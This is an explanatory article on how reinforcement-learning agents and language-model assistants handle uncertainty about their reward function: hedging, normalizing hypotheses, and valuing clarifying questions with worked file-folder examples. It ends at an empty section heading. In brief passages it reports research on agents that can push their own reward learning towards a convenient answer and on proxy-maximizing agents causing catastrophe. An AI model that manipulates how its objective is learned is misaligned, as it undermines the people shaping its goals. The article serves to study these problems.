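# Hedging Across Possible Reward Functions or Finding Out Which One Is Right

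## Acting when several reward functions could be the right one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents learn from scores. A reward function is the rule that assigns those scores to what happens, with higher totals meaning better behaviour. Often, several reward functions fit what people have told an agent but call for different actions. The agent can hedge, choosing an action based on how well the action does under several candidates without settling which is right, or it can resolve the uncertainty by gathering evidence until it knows. Moral philosophers study a closely related problem, how a person should act without knowing which moral theory is correct, and some of the tools below come from them.

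The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of world states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a horizon, which is the number of steps the agent has. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the formalism doesn't specify where the reward function comes from, and that in practice a fallible person has to write it down or supply the data for it.

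### Why a stated reward is only evidence

People write reward functions with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose method infers the intended reward from the written one, describe an engineer who scores a robot for reaching its target quickly and keeping off the grass, but who never thought of lava. A reward function that penalises lava would produce the same behaviour as hers on every terrain she tested, so her leaving lava out is no evidence that she wanted the robot to ignore it.

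A statement of the intended reward can also convey only a limited amount of information. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, treat the intended reward as an unknown random variable and the proxy, the reward the agent receives, as built from a message about it. A message of *k* bits carries at most *k* bits of information about the intended reward, however well the agent interprets it. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains a company's software, with a proxy made from counts of passed tests, human ratings, a written constitution or a mixture of them. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy over outcomes brings about a catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe.

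The evidence about what someone wants can also conflict. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) imagine a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from her words will be confident that she wants toast, while one that learns from her choices will be confident that she wants cake. At least one of the systems relies on a wrong assumption about her, but it is unclear which.

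A reward hypothesis is a candidate for the reward function that the people concerned intend. The agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it gives to these hypotheses after taking the evidence into account.

### The project folder

Suppose someone tells an agent to tidy a project folder full of old files. Under hypothesis A, the owner wants the old files gone. Under hypothesis B, people still need them, and tidying means leaving them where colleagues can find them. The agent can delete the files, leave them alone, or move them to an archive.

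| Action | Payoff if A is true | Payoff if B is true | Expected payoff with probability 0.6 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Leave | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Archive | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |

The agent could reach 0.6 by starting at even odds and then receiving an instruction that owners whose old files are clutter give one and a half times as often as owners who need theirs. By Bayes' rule, the instruction raises the probability of A only from 0.5 to 0.6.

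Archiving has the highest expected payoff, even though it isn't the best option under either hypothesis. An agent that acted only on the likelier hypothesis would delete the files, which at these odds has the lowest expected payoff of the three options. Philosophers call the moral version of that rule "My Favorite Theory", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists this kind of recklessness first among the objections to it.

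The compromise is the best choice over a wide range of odds. If *p* is the probability of A, the expected payoffs are 30*p* − 20 for deleting, 8 − 8*p* for leaving and 5 + *p* for archiving. Archiving beats leaving when *p* is above 1/3, and it beats deleting when *p* is below 25/29, or about 0.86.

### Why uncertainty alone changes little

A short proof shows that uncertainty about the reward does not make an agent cautious if the agent maximizes expected reward and will learn nothing more.

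Write A(s) and B(s) for the rewards of a state s under the two hypotheses, and fix any policy. Its expected value is

*p* · E[Σ A(s)] + (1 − *p*) · E[Σ B(s)]

where Σ adds up the rewards of the states that the agent visits and E averages over the ways a run can go. Which states the agent visits depends on its policy and on the world. It does not depend on which hypothesis is true, so the two expectations run over the same histories. The weights *p* and 1 − *p* are constants. Expectations add, so the expression equals

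E[Σ (*p* · A(s) + (1 − *p*) · B(s))]

The inner bracket is itself a reward function, the average of A and B. Since the equality holds for every policy, the best policy under uncertainty is the best policy for the average reward. In the folder example, an agent that is certain the payoffs are −2, 3.2 and 5.6 acts just like one that is unsure whether A or B is right.

Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007 for problems with finitely many states, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts the proof to a more general setting. Minimizing expected regret, the average shortfall from the best achievable payoff, ranks the options in the same order as maximizing expected reward. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) shows that this is because the best achievable payoff under each hypothesis does not depend on what the agent does, so subtracting it cannot change the order.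 In the folder example, the expected regrets are 11.2 for deleting, 6 for leaving and 3.6 for archiving, which gives the same order as before. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same fact to prove that if the lowest achievable expected regret is zero, the policy for the average reward is optimal under every remaining hypothesis, so the agent has nothing to hedge against.

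The agent archives the files because 5.6 is the largest number in the last column. It gives no extra weight to safety. If the probability of A rises to 0.9, deleting is worth 7 and archiving 5.9, so the agent deletes. It accepts a one in ten chance of losing 20, although archiving would have guaranteed at least 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to planning with the mean in this way because it discards the uncertainty they had worked to obtain.

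This result also means that Marklund and colleagues' theorem can apply to an agent that averages over reward hypotheses. An average over a thousand hypotheses is still one fixed reward function, built from the same limited message. If it scores outcomes and meets the theorem's technical assumptions, the theorem covers it like any other proxy, so uncertainty about the reward does not by itself protect against the problem the theorem describes.

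The proof has two weak points, and anything that makes a reward-uncertain agent behave differently has to go through one of them.

One assumption is that *p* stays constant. If evidence is still to come, the weights depend on what the agent will have seen by the end. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) therefore weights each reward function by its probability given the whole history. The agent still maximizes a single function, but that function depends on entire histories, and the agent's actions can influence the weights. This influence is useful when the actions reveal which reward function is right, but dangerous when they can push the learning process towards a convenient answer. The same paper describes an agent that, for this reason, is certain to give up reward under every one of its reward functions.

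An agent that can still learn has reasons to act that the average reward leaves out. Krasheninnikov and colleagues name two besides immediate reward. The first is to learn about the reward, which has a value of information, the expected gain from deciding after getting an answer rather than before. The second is to preserve option value, the value of remaining able to pursue several goals later. In the folder example, archiving today preserves option value because the agent can still delete tomorrow, whereas deleting today rules out archiving later. They add that the agent cannot simply do all of its learning first, because a household robot should be able to bake a cake without first knowing how the walls should look. Both reasons disappear once there is no more evidence to gain about the reward. Rohin Shah, in a comment on the forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*,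 agrees that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while there is still information to gain about it.

The other weak point is the averaging. One alternative is to plan for the worst plausible hypothesis. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) do nearly the opposite in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. They observe that ordinary training over a distribution of reward functions often collapses to average, unspecialised behaviour, and they want variety for tasks such as generating text. They draw several outputs from the policy and one reward function, then score the whole set by its best member under that function. They prove that if *m* hypotheses are equally likely and each has exactly one right answer, different from all the others, the only optimal policy gives each right answer probability 1/*m*, for any set size of two or more.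 Under the plain average, any mixture of the right answers does equally well, so training can settle on just one.

Suppose the agent in the folder example can offer the owner two plans, and she picks the one that suits her. The best pair is then "delete" and "leave", worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, and the compromise is no longer chosen. But scoring a set of plans by its best member makes sense only if somebody can choose among them afterwards, so it would be a bad guide for an agent that has to carry out one plan unsupervised.

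### Putting the hypotheses on one scale

Averaging requires a point under A to be worth the same as a point under B, and often nothing guarantees that. Multiplying all of B's payoffs by 10, to −200, 80 and 50, changes neither B's ranking of the actions nor its ranking of gambles among them. But with a 0.6 probability on A, the expected payoffs become −74 for deleting, 32 for leaving and 23.6 for archiving, so the agent leaves the files alone. At these odds, archiving has the highest expected payoff only if the multiplier on B is between 0.24 and 3. With a smaller multiplier the agent deletes the files, and with a larger one it leaves them alone.

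Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the Scale Problem. Preferences over gambles determine a utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so equally good representations of the same preferences can produce different recommendations. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe the engineering version, in which a reward function in "micro-utils" gets undue weight against one in "utils". A related problem is swamping. In Makins's example, a lottery winner has 0.4 credence in a theory that values a malaria charity at 1,000 and her family at 10, and 0.6 credence in a theory that values them at 40 and 60. The charity's expected value is 424 and her family's is 40, almost entirely because the less probable theory uses larger numbers.

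The zero point of each reward function matters less when actions are judged by their average payoff. Adding a constant to B raises every action's average equally, so their ranking stays the same. Judging actions by their worst cases can change the ranking. The original payoffs favour archiving, which guarantees 5, but adding 100 to every payoff under B makes deleting the better choice, because each action's worst case is now its payoff under A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case, so they also had to fix a common reference point. They tried the starting state, the typical behaviour in training and a measure of the total reward available.

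One family of conventions sets the unit by rescaling each hypothesis's payoffs by a statistic of those payoffs. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several of these conventions by a principle of equal say, which holds that equally probable hypotheses should have equal influence on what the agent does. Four of the conventions give the following results for the three actions in the folder.

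| Quantity set equal under A and B | Resulting multiplier on B's payoffs | Choice with 0.6 on A | Choice with 0.7 on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (payoffs as given) | 1 | Archive | Archive |
| Best minus worst (range) | 0.36 | Archive | Delete |
| Variance | 0.33 | Archive | Delete |
| Best minus average | 0.45 | Archive | Archive |
| Average minus worst | 0.30 | Archive | Delete |

At 0.6 the convention makes no difference. At 0.7 it decides whether the files survive.

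Each row rests on a different idea of what it means for hypotheses to have equal stakes. Equalizing the range assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally under every hypothesis. In *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) derives this convention from axioms for groups, showing that adding up utilities scaled from 0 to 1, while averaging beliefs, is the only method that responds to members' preferences in the right direction and ignores preferences over redundant actions. The forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* interprets best minus average as the amount of utility an agent would give up to learn its own utility function, if it knew nothing about that function and would otherwise act at random. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both conventions that use the average in this way, because these conventions treat a hypothesis with a few terrible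 options differently from its mirror image with a few wonderful ones.

They also reject equalizing the theories' ranges. Their example is a woman with 99% credence in a bounded utilitarianism, whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. With equal ranges, one lie to a murderer at the door counts as heavily as the ten billion lives of agony, so the theory she thinks is only 1% likely governs nearly everything she does. They prefer equalizing variance, which depends on the spread of all the options, not just the two extremes.

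Equalizing variance has its own defect, which Ecoffet and Lehman found in simulated trolley problems. Their agent could divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. When they added a "doomsday" action that neither moral theory would ever choose, the agent often stopped diverting the trolley. Doomsday was so bad on the utilitarian scale that it increased that theory's variance and reduced its influence on whether to divert the trolley. The same problem arises in the folder example if there is a fourth action, wiping the whole disk, with payoffs of −10 under A and −1,000 under B. Equal range and equal variance now both multiply B's payoffs by about 0.02. This makes the agent delete the files at 0.6, even though it would never wipe the disk.

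Some of this comes from normalizing one decision at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend normalizing across all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by their prior probabilities. Otherwise the agent's preferences can be cyclic, with the first option beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. Normalizing decision by decision also makes every folder equally important under B, whether it holds ten years of research or two screenshots. They concede that their version is much harder to use, and it requires the agent to have a probability distribution over every option it could ever meet.

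They also report a more basic objection, that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. If a hypothesis really implies higher stakes, shrinking them to give the others more influence discards information. That objection looks strong for reward hypotheses. The table uses −20 because losing files that people need is worse than keeping files that they don't. Equalizing the ranges removes that difference and, at 0.7, makes the agent less careful.

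The alternative is to find something that the hypotheses value equally and use it to calibrate them. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defends a modest version for moral theories that share principles. If two theories agree about welfare and disagree only about whether beauty also matters, a unit of welfare can serve as the common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia's main reservation is the method's limited scope, since utilitarian and Kantian theories have no obvious overlap. A bolder view is that all moral theories use one universal scale of how choiceworthy an action is. This would remove the problem if true, but it is hard to see what evidence could show that two theories with the same ranking of all actions and outcomes differ on such a scale.

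Reward hypotheses about one person's instructions can often be compared on a common scale. A and B disagree about whether people need the files, but an hour of the owner's time is plausibly worth the same to her under both. If one unit in the table is a fixed amount of that time under both hypotheses, multiplying B's payoffs by 10 is no longer a change of units. It amounts to a factual claim that losing the files would take up ten times as many hours of her time.

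Where no such yardstick exists, Makins proposes measuring how much the person choosing would want each option, supposing each theory were true. All the numbers then describe one person's desires, and even a theory that only lists prohibitions can be included in the sum. The proposal assumes that people can compare desires across suppositions, which the philosopher Richard Bradley has denied. It also changes whose judgement sets the scale. For the folder, the natural person to consult is the owner, who could compare how bad it would be to lose the files if people need them with how good it would be to have them gone if they are clutter. Learning this requires asking her a question, even if nobody has yet asked her whether people need the files.

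## What a question about the reward is worth

Suppose the agent can ask the owner whether anyone still needs the old files, and her answer is always right. With probability 0.6 she will say that the files are clutter, and the agent will delete them for a payoff of 10. With probability 0.4 she will say that people need them, and the agent will leave them alone for a payoff of 8. Asking therefore has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, compared with 5.6 for archiving without asking. The difference, 3.6, is the question's value of information, and the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is smaller than that.

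Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general calculation for language-model agents that must choose between questioning a user and acting. Write b for the agent's current probabilities over the reward hypotheses, and V(b) for the expected payoff of the best action under those probabilities. A question q has several possible answers y, each with probability P(y), and b_y is the posterior after answer y. Then

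VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

where Σ adds over the possible answers. If asking costs c, the agent picks the question with the largest VoI(q) − c, and it acts at once if that figure is zero or less for every question.

The value of information from a perfect answer equals the expected regret of the best action the agent could take now, which is why 3.6 also appeared earlier as the expected regret of archiving. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses this equivalence to model when people ask for clarification instead of answering immediately.

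If the agent couldn't archive the files, its best option without asking would be to leave them, for an expected reward of 3.2, and the same question would be worth 6.0. A good hedge like archiving makes a perfect answer less valuable because it improves the result of acting now but adds nothing after the answer, since it isn't the best action under either hypothesis.

### Good's theorem

If asking a question carries no penalty, it can never lower the expected reward of an agent that maximizes expected reward. Philosophers call this Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s.

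The proof rests on the fact that the agent can always ignore the answer. If it does, its expected payoff, averaged over the possible answers, is what it would have been without asking. Choosing afresh after each answer can only improve on that. In symbols, let g(y, a) be the probability of answer y times the expected payoff of action a given that answer. Then

Σ max g(y, a) ≥ max Σ g(y, a)

where Σ adds over answers and max picks the best action. The left side is the value of choosing after the answer, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. They are equal only if some single action is best after every possible answer.

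A graph of each action's expected payoff against *p*, the probability of A, shows the same point. Each action gives a straight line, and the agent's best payoff at each *p* is the highest of the three. It falls along the "leave" line until *p* is 1/3, rises gently along the "archive" line until 25/29, and then climbs steeply along the "delete" line. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it.

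Each possible answer moves *p* to a new value, and the average of these values, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the old *p*. The expected payoff after asking therefore lies on a straight line joining points of the curve, at or above the curve. For a perfect answer, the line runs from 8 at *p* = 0 to 10 at *p* = 1. At *p* = 0.6 the line is at 9.2, 3.6 above the curve. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem corresponds to a convex function of the agent's beliefs, and vice versa. So nothing stronger than convexity holds for all decisions, and further questions need not have diminishing returns.

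One condition of the theorem is that asking must not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Similarly, a question about the folder could alarm the owner into locking it, which would leave the agent with fewer options. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that when someone acquires information, other people's responses can reduce welfare.

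The agent must also be certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then pick the best action. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent without this certainty can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. The folder example shows how this could happen. If the owner's answers are right 75% of the time but the agent treats them as certain, it will delete the files whenever she says "clutter" and leave them whenever she says "needed". Its expected payoff is then 4.9, less than the 5.6 it would have got by archiving without asking.

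The owner may not have made up her mind either. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for people who are unsure what they value. In their model, a person divides an option into finer versions and considers how much she values each one. Archiving, for example, could mean a searchable folder or a compressed file that takes a day to retrieve. She does not expect reflection to raise or lower her valuation of the option as a whole, but she thinks the versions may differ in value. Under these and some broader conditions, reflecting before choosing has positive expected value, because she may find a version that is better than the option seemed as a whole. Asking the owner to think can therefore be worthwhile even when she has no answer ready.

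### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Suppose instead that the owner's answer is right 80% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. If she says that the files are clutter, the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.857. Deleting is better than archiving only above 0.862, so the agent still archives. If she says that people need the files, the probability of A falls to 0.27, and the agent leaves them alone. Only the second reply changes the agent's action. It has probability 0.44 and improves the expected payoff by about 0.55, so the question is worth 0.24, a fifteenth of what a perfect answer would be worth.

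The table below compares answers of different reliability. Information gain is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty, in bits. An agent with even odds between two hypotheses has one bit of uncertainty, and an agent that is certain has none.

| How often the answer is right | Information gain (bits) | Action after "clutter" | Action after "needed" | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
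| 75% | 0.18 | Archive | Archive | 0 |
| 80% | 0.27 | Archive | Leave | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.51 | Delete | Leave | 1.88 |
| 100% | 0.97 | Delete | Leave | 3.6 |

The archive makes mediocre answers almost worthless here. Without it, an 80% reliable answer would be worth 2.56, because the agent would delete the files after hearing "clutter" instead of leaving them. But a hedge can also make an unreliable answer more useful. If the probability of A is 0.95, an agent with no archive will delete the files whatever an 80% reliable owner says, so asking her is pointless. An agent with an archive will use it if she says "needed", which makes the question worth 0.24.

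It also matters which mistakes the owner makes. Roboticists often assume that people choose more reliably when the options differ more in value. The robot in Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, keeps a posterior over reward functions and asks a person to choose between two actions when the value of information passes a threshold. The robot's model of the person gives the first action a probability of

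1 / (1 + exp(β · (Q₂ − Q₁)))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of the two actions and a larger β means fewer mistakes. Suppose the agent asks the owner, "Delete or archive?", and β is 0.35. Under A the two actions are worth 10 and 6, and she picks deletion about 80% of the time. Under B they are worth −20 and 5, and she almost never picks deletion. This question is worth about 2.4, ten times as much as one with 80% reliability under both hypotheses, because the owner hardly ever makes the mistake that would destroy files people need.

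A second unreliable answer can be worth more than the first. Two independent answers that are each right 80% of the time are worth 1.76 together, over seven times the value of one, mainly because two replies of "clutter" are enough to justify deleting the files. The method of Dong and colleagues looks only one question ahead, so if asking each question reduced the reward by 0.5, an agent using it would not ask at all, although asking twice would leave it 0.76 better off. Myers and colleagues' robot also values each question as though it were the last. The gain from a second question depends on the answers being independent, however, and an owner who has forgotten about a colleague's project will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

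### Information gain and decision value

The 75% answer removes 0.18 bits of uncertainty but is worth nothing, because the agent archives the files whatever the owner says. Information gain counts any change in the agent's beliefs, while value of information counts only changes that lead to better actions. The owner's reply can also matter by giving permission, which *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) tracks separately from beliefs. An agent that may not delete anything without consent has a reason to ask even if it is already sure what the owner wants.

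A question can be worth more when the agent is less uncertain. In the folder example, a perfect answer is worth 3.5 at even odds. Its value peaks at 3.86 when the probability of A is about 0.86, where deleting and archiving have the same expected payoff. At a probability of 0.95, a perfect answer removes only 0.29 bits of uncertainty but is worth 1.4. An 80% reliable answer when the probability of A is 0.6 removes nearly as much uncertainty, 0.27 bits, but is worth about a sixth as much as the perfect answer at 0.95.

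This is a problem for agents that ask only when their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent that is 95% confident in A would delete the files without asking, however small the penalty for a question. Dong and colleagues compared confidence thresholds with choosing by value of information on a mixture of guessing games, in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and diagnosing the right disease earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, choosing by value of information scored 14.14, while the best threshold they found scored 11.49.

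A fact can also sound important but make no difference to the best plan. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which an agent has incomplete or outdated records and a person knows the missing facts. They measure a fact's importance by how much the safest plan could still lose while the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. In one task, the agent plans a candy blend using records that give the wrong prices for two syrups. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it would gain nothing. The true price of maltose lowers the best possible profit from $5,110 to $2,800 and changes the best blend. The four language models they tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed a plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

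The importance of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In another of their tasks, the agent schedules shared rides. A 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference if the agent knows only the records, but it matters once the agent knows the other missing facts. The value of asking several questions can therefore differ from the sum of their separate values.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by how much the answers would help identify the best policy. In one example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Only two routes could be optimal. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so how much the person likes cherries or pears does not affect which route is better. The robot needs to ask only two questions instead of four, one about the apple and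 one about the corn.

Their method works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that yields the most information about that difference.
4. Update the posterior with the answer and repeat. When the questions run out, use the best policy for the average reward.

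In two simulated tasks where a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, the method's regret after 20 questions was 2.4 and 2.2. The alternatives, which included choosing questions at random and choosing those that gave the most information about the reward itself, had regrets between 11.8 and 17.5. The method's reward model was not always more accurate overall, because the method does not correct errors that don't affect the choice. That saves questions on the task at hand, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the resulting model may generalize poorly to other environments. The method also took about 40 hours per run, compared with two or three for the alternatives, and it did worse than random questions on a few standard locomotion tasks.

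Drawing candidates in this way leaves out hedges. In the folder example, every draw is either A or B, so the only candidates are deleting the folder and leaving it. The agent therefore chooses the same question whether or not an archive exists, even though the archive reduces the value of a perfect answer from 6.0 to 3.6. This does no harm when the agent has a fixed number of questions to ask, as in Lindner and colleagues' experiments. An agent that also has to decide whether to ask needs to calculate the value of information.

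### What asking costs

The most obvious drawback of asking is that it takes the other person's time. If the payoffs in the folder example are in units of the owner's time, the time she spends answering can be subtracted directly from the gain, and a perfect answer that takes her one unit leaves a net gain of 2.6. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, count reading the question, writing the answer and putting up with a wrong action as separate burdens on the user. A question is also more disruptive when it breaks the owner's concentration than when she is already talking to the agent. Waiting for her reply delays the work, and a reply that arrives after the agent has had to act is worth nothing for that decision.

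An answer is worth less when it contains mistakes or leaves things out. Tang and colleagues ran 79 sessions with 19 people and found that when an agent had proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the same role with no special calibration left it out in only 7% of replies, so an agent developed with simulated users could easily overestimate what it will learn from real ones. If 43% of the owner's replies didn't mention whether people need the files, and the agent learned nothing from the omission, the question would be worth about 2.1 instead of 3.6.

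A question is worth more when its answer applies to many decisions. Archiving a folder without asking gives up an expected 3.6, so if the owner has ten such folders and one answer settles what to do with all of them, a perfect answer is worth 36. If asking carries a penalty of 10, the agent should archive without asking when there are one or two folders, and ask when there are three or more. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) gives a general form of this calculation. If a question carries a penalty of c, succeeds with probability η, and reduces the loss on each of m decisions from g to ε, its net value is at least η · m · (g − ε) − c. The formula applies when the same situation keeps recurring and the agent's current action doesn't affect it.

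### Deciding when to ask again

An agent with many decisions ahead has to keep weighing whether to ask another question or act on what it knows. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study this as a "bandit alignment problem". In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs and sees the payoff of each one it tries. In Jeon and Van Roy's version, the agent sees only which of two outcomes an action produces, and its reward depends on how much the person likes that outcome. It can learn the person's preferences only by asking, and each question uses up a step and subtracts one unit of reward.

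Several standard methods fail at this because their total regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. Asking at fixed intervals fails because each question adds to the regret and the agent never stops asking. Asking many questions at first and then none fails because there is always some chance that the agent has settled on the wrong action, which it will then repeat forever.

Thompson sampling fails for a different reason. This popular method draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Asking a question reduces the reward by one unit, while every other action has an expected reward of zero or more, so asking is not the best action under any hypothesis. The agent never asks, so it learns nothing about the person's preferences and keeps choosing among the other actions at random.

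Thompson sampling overlooks hedging in the folder example for the same reason. The agent would delete the files with probability 0.6 and leave them with probability 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.08. Archiving and asking are both much better, but only because the agent is uncertain. Neither is the best action once the agent assumes a hypothesis is true.

Jeon and Van Roy use information-directed sampling instead. At each step, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimize

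(expected regret of this step)² / (information gained in this step)

It accepts a costly step only if the step teaches it enough. Total regret can't exceed the square root of the sum of these ratios, times the square root of all the information gained. Since the total information grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, keeping the ratios low keeps the regret low. With |A| actions, counting questions as actions, Jeon and Van Roy prove that total regret after T steps is at most

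√(33 · ln(4T)) · |A|^(3/4) · T^(3/4)

so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. In simulations with 16 ordinary actions, the regret grew more slowly than this, roughly with the square root of T. Agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 steps and then stopped were still often wrong about the best action, and their regret continued to grow linearly.

An agent is working through a long series of identical folders, and it can ask a question and get a perfect answer by using one step and giving up one unit of reward. Archiving has an expected regret of 3.6, and the agent learns nothing from it. Asking has an expected regret of 10.2, because the agent gives up one unit plus the 9.2 it could have earned on that step if it had known the truth. The ratio is lowest when the agent asks with probability 3.6/6.6, or about 0.55, and archives otherwise. The agent repeats this until it has asked,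 and then makes no more mistakes.

The ratio does not include the number of folders left, so the agent would be just as likely to ask before the last folder as before the first, even though the answer is far more useful before the first. The ratio also counts all information about the person's preferences, including preferences about actions the agent has already ruled out. In Jeon and Van Roy's problem every question carries the same penalty, so the rule favours the most informative question, whether or not its answer could change the agent's choice.

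Shihab and colleagues return to valuing a question by its effect on the decision. Their agent learns to carry out simple instructions in a simulated grid of rooms, and it can pay a language model for advice. The advice is about which action to take, not what the reward is, but the agent faces the same choice about whether to ask. Before each call, it predicts the possible replies, works out what it would do after each one, and estimates how much better that would be than acting without advice. It then subtracts a margin for error and asks only if the remainder is at least the price of the call.

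When this agent had to go to a named object and used the smaller of two advisors, it earned an average return of 0.122 with 75 calls to the advisor over 60 episodes. An agent that never asked for advice earned 0.093. One that asked whenever it was uncertain made 557 calls and earned 0.087. One that asked at every step made 3,408 calls and earned 0.056, because it kept replacing its own improving decisions with poor advice.

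The evidence that the agent picked the right moments to ask is much weaker. An agent that made the same number of calls as early as possible did about as well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from asking rarely and on a task where advice helped. On a second task, advice brought no gain, but the agent still made about 60 calls. Shihab and colleagues also prove that, with a wide enough margin for error, the agent never asks a question that isn't worth asking, but the margin their proof required was so wide that the agent never asked at all.

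## Whether language-model assistants ask when they should

The calculations so far assumed two hypotheses and known payoffs. A language-model assistant has to work from a user's message, so before it can put a value on a question, it must estimate what the message could mean, how likely each meaning is, and how much a wrong guess would matter. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a method in which a language model makes these estimates itself, with no extra training, and asks only when the value of information exceeds the burden of asking.

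### How REVOIR chooses between asking and acting

Suppose a user types "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" There is a 1947 film, a 1994 remake and several television versions. REVOIR goes through these steps at each turn:

1. The model writes five guesses about what the user means. It scores each guess for how well it fits the conversation and scales the scores so that they add up to 1, like probabilities.
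2. It drafts an answer and grades the draft against each guess. The weighted average of the grades is the expected reward for answering now.
3. It writes five possible questions. For each question and each guess, it simulates the reply that a user with that intent would give, revises the weights, drafts the answer it would then give, and grades that answer.
4. It subtracts the costs of the messages. In the trivia experiment below, a message is free up to a word budget. Beyond that, the cost rises steadily and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget.
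5. It asks the best question if that is worth more than answering now. Otherwise it answers.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that models clarify poorly when they have not first listed the possible readings of a request.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two methods that use similar weighted guesses but don't account for the quality of the final answer. One picks questions by information gain, minus the same message penalties. The other keeps asking until the entropy of the weights, a measure of how spread out they are, falls below a preset threshold.

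### Trivia questions with several readings

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous trivia questions with a separate correct answer for each reading. One language model played a user who had a particular reading in mind, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version, the assistant's first answer was final, while in the other the user could reject an answer and explain what the question meant. The table gives averages per conversation for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

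| Method | Questions (answer final) | Grade | Questions (corrections allowed) | Corrections | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| Information gain, small budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.2 | 0.550 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.569 |
| Information gain, large budget | 8.2 | 0.529 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.556 |
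| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Ordinary reasoning prompt | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Model that sees the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |

The information-gain method keeps asking questions because another reply nearly always reduces its uncertainty, even when that reply wouldn't change the final answer. REVOIR stops asking earlier and gets slightly higher grades at both of these budgets.

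The differences in grades are small. A model that saw the right answer and only had to put it into words scored 0.12 higher than one that answered immediately. When answers were final, REVOIR gained about a third of that difference with two questions. Prompting the model to reason before each step worked about as well as REVOIR on this model, though it took more questions when corrections were allowed. With corrections allowed, the information-gain method got the best grade, 0.577, at a medium budget, after 5.7 questions and 1.3 corrections. REVOIR's advantage is mostly that it interrupts the user less. On the larger GPT-5.4-mini, when answers were final, the two comparison methods got grades similar to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

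### Why acting can be a way of asking

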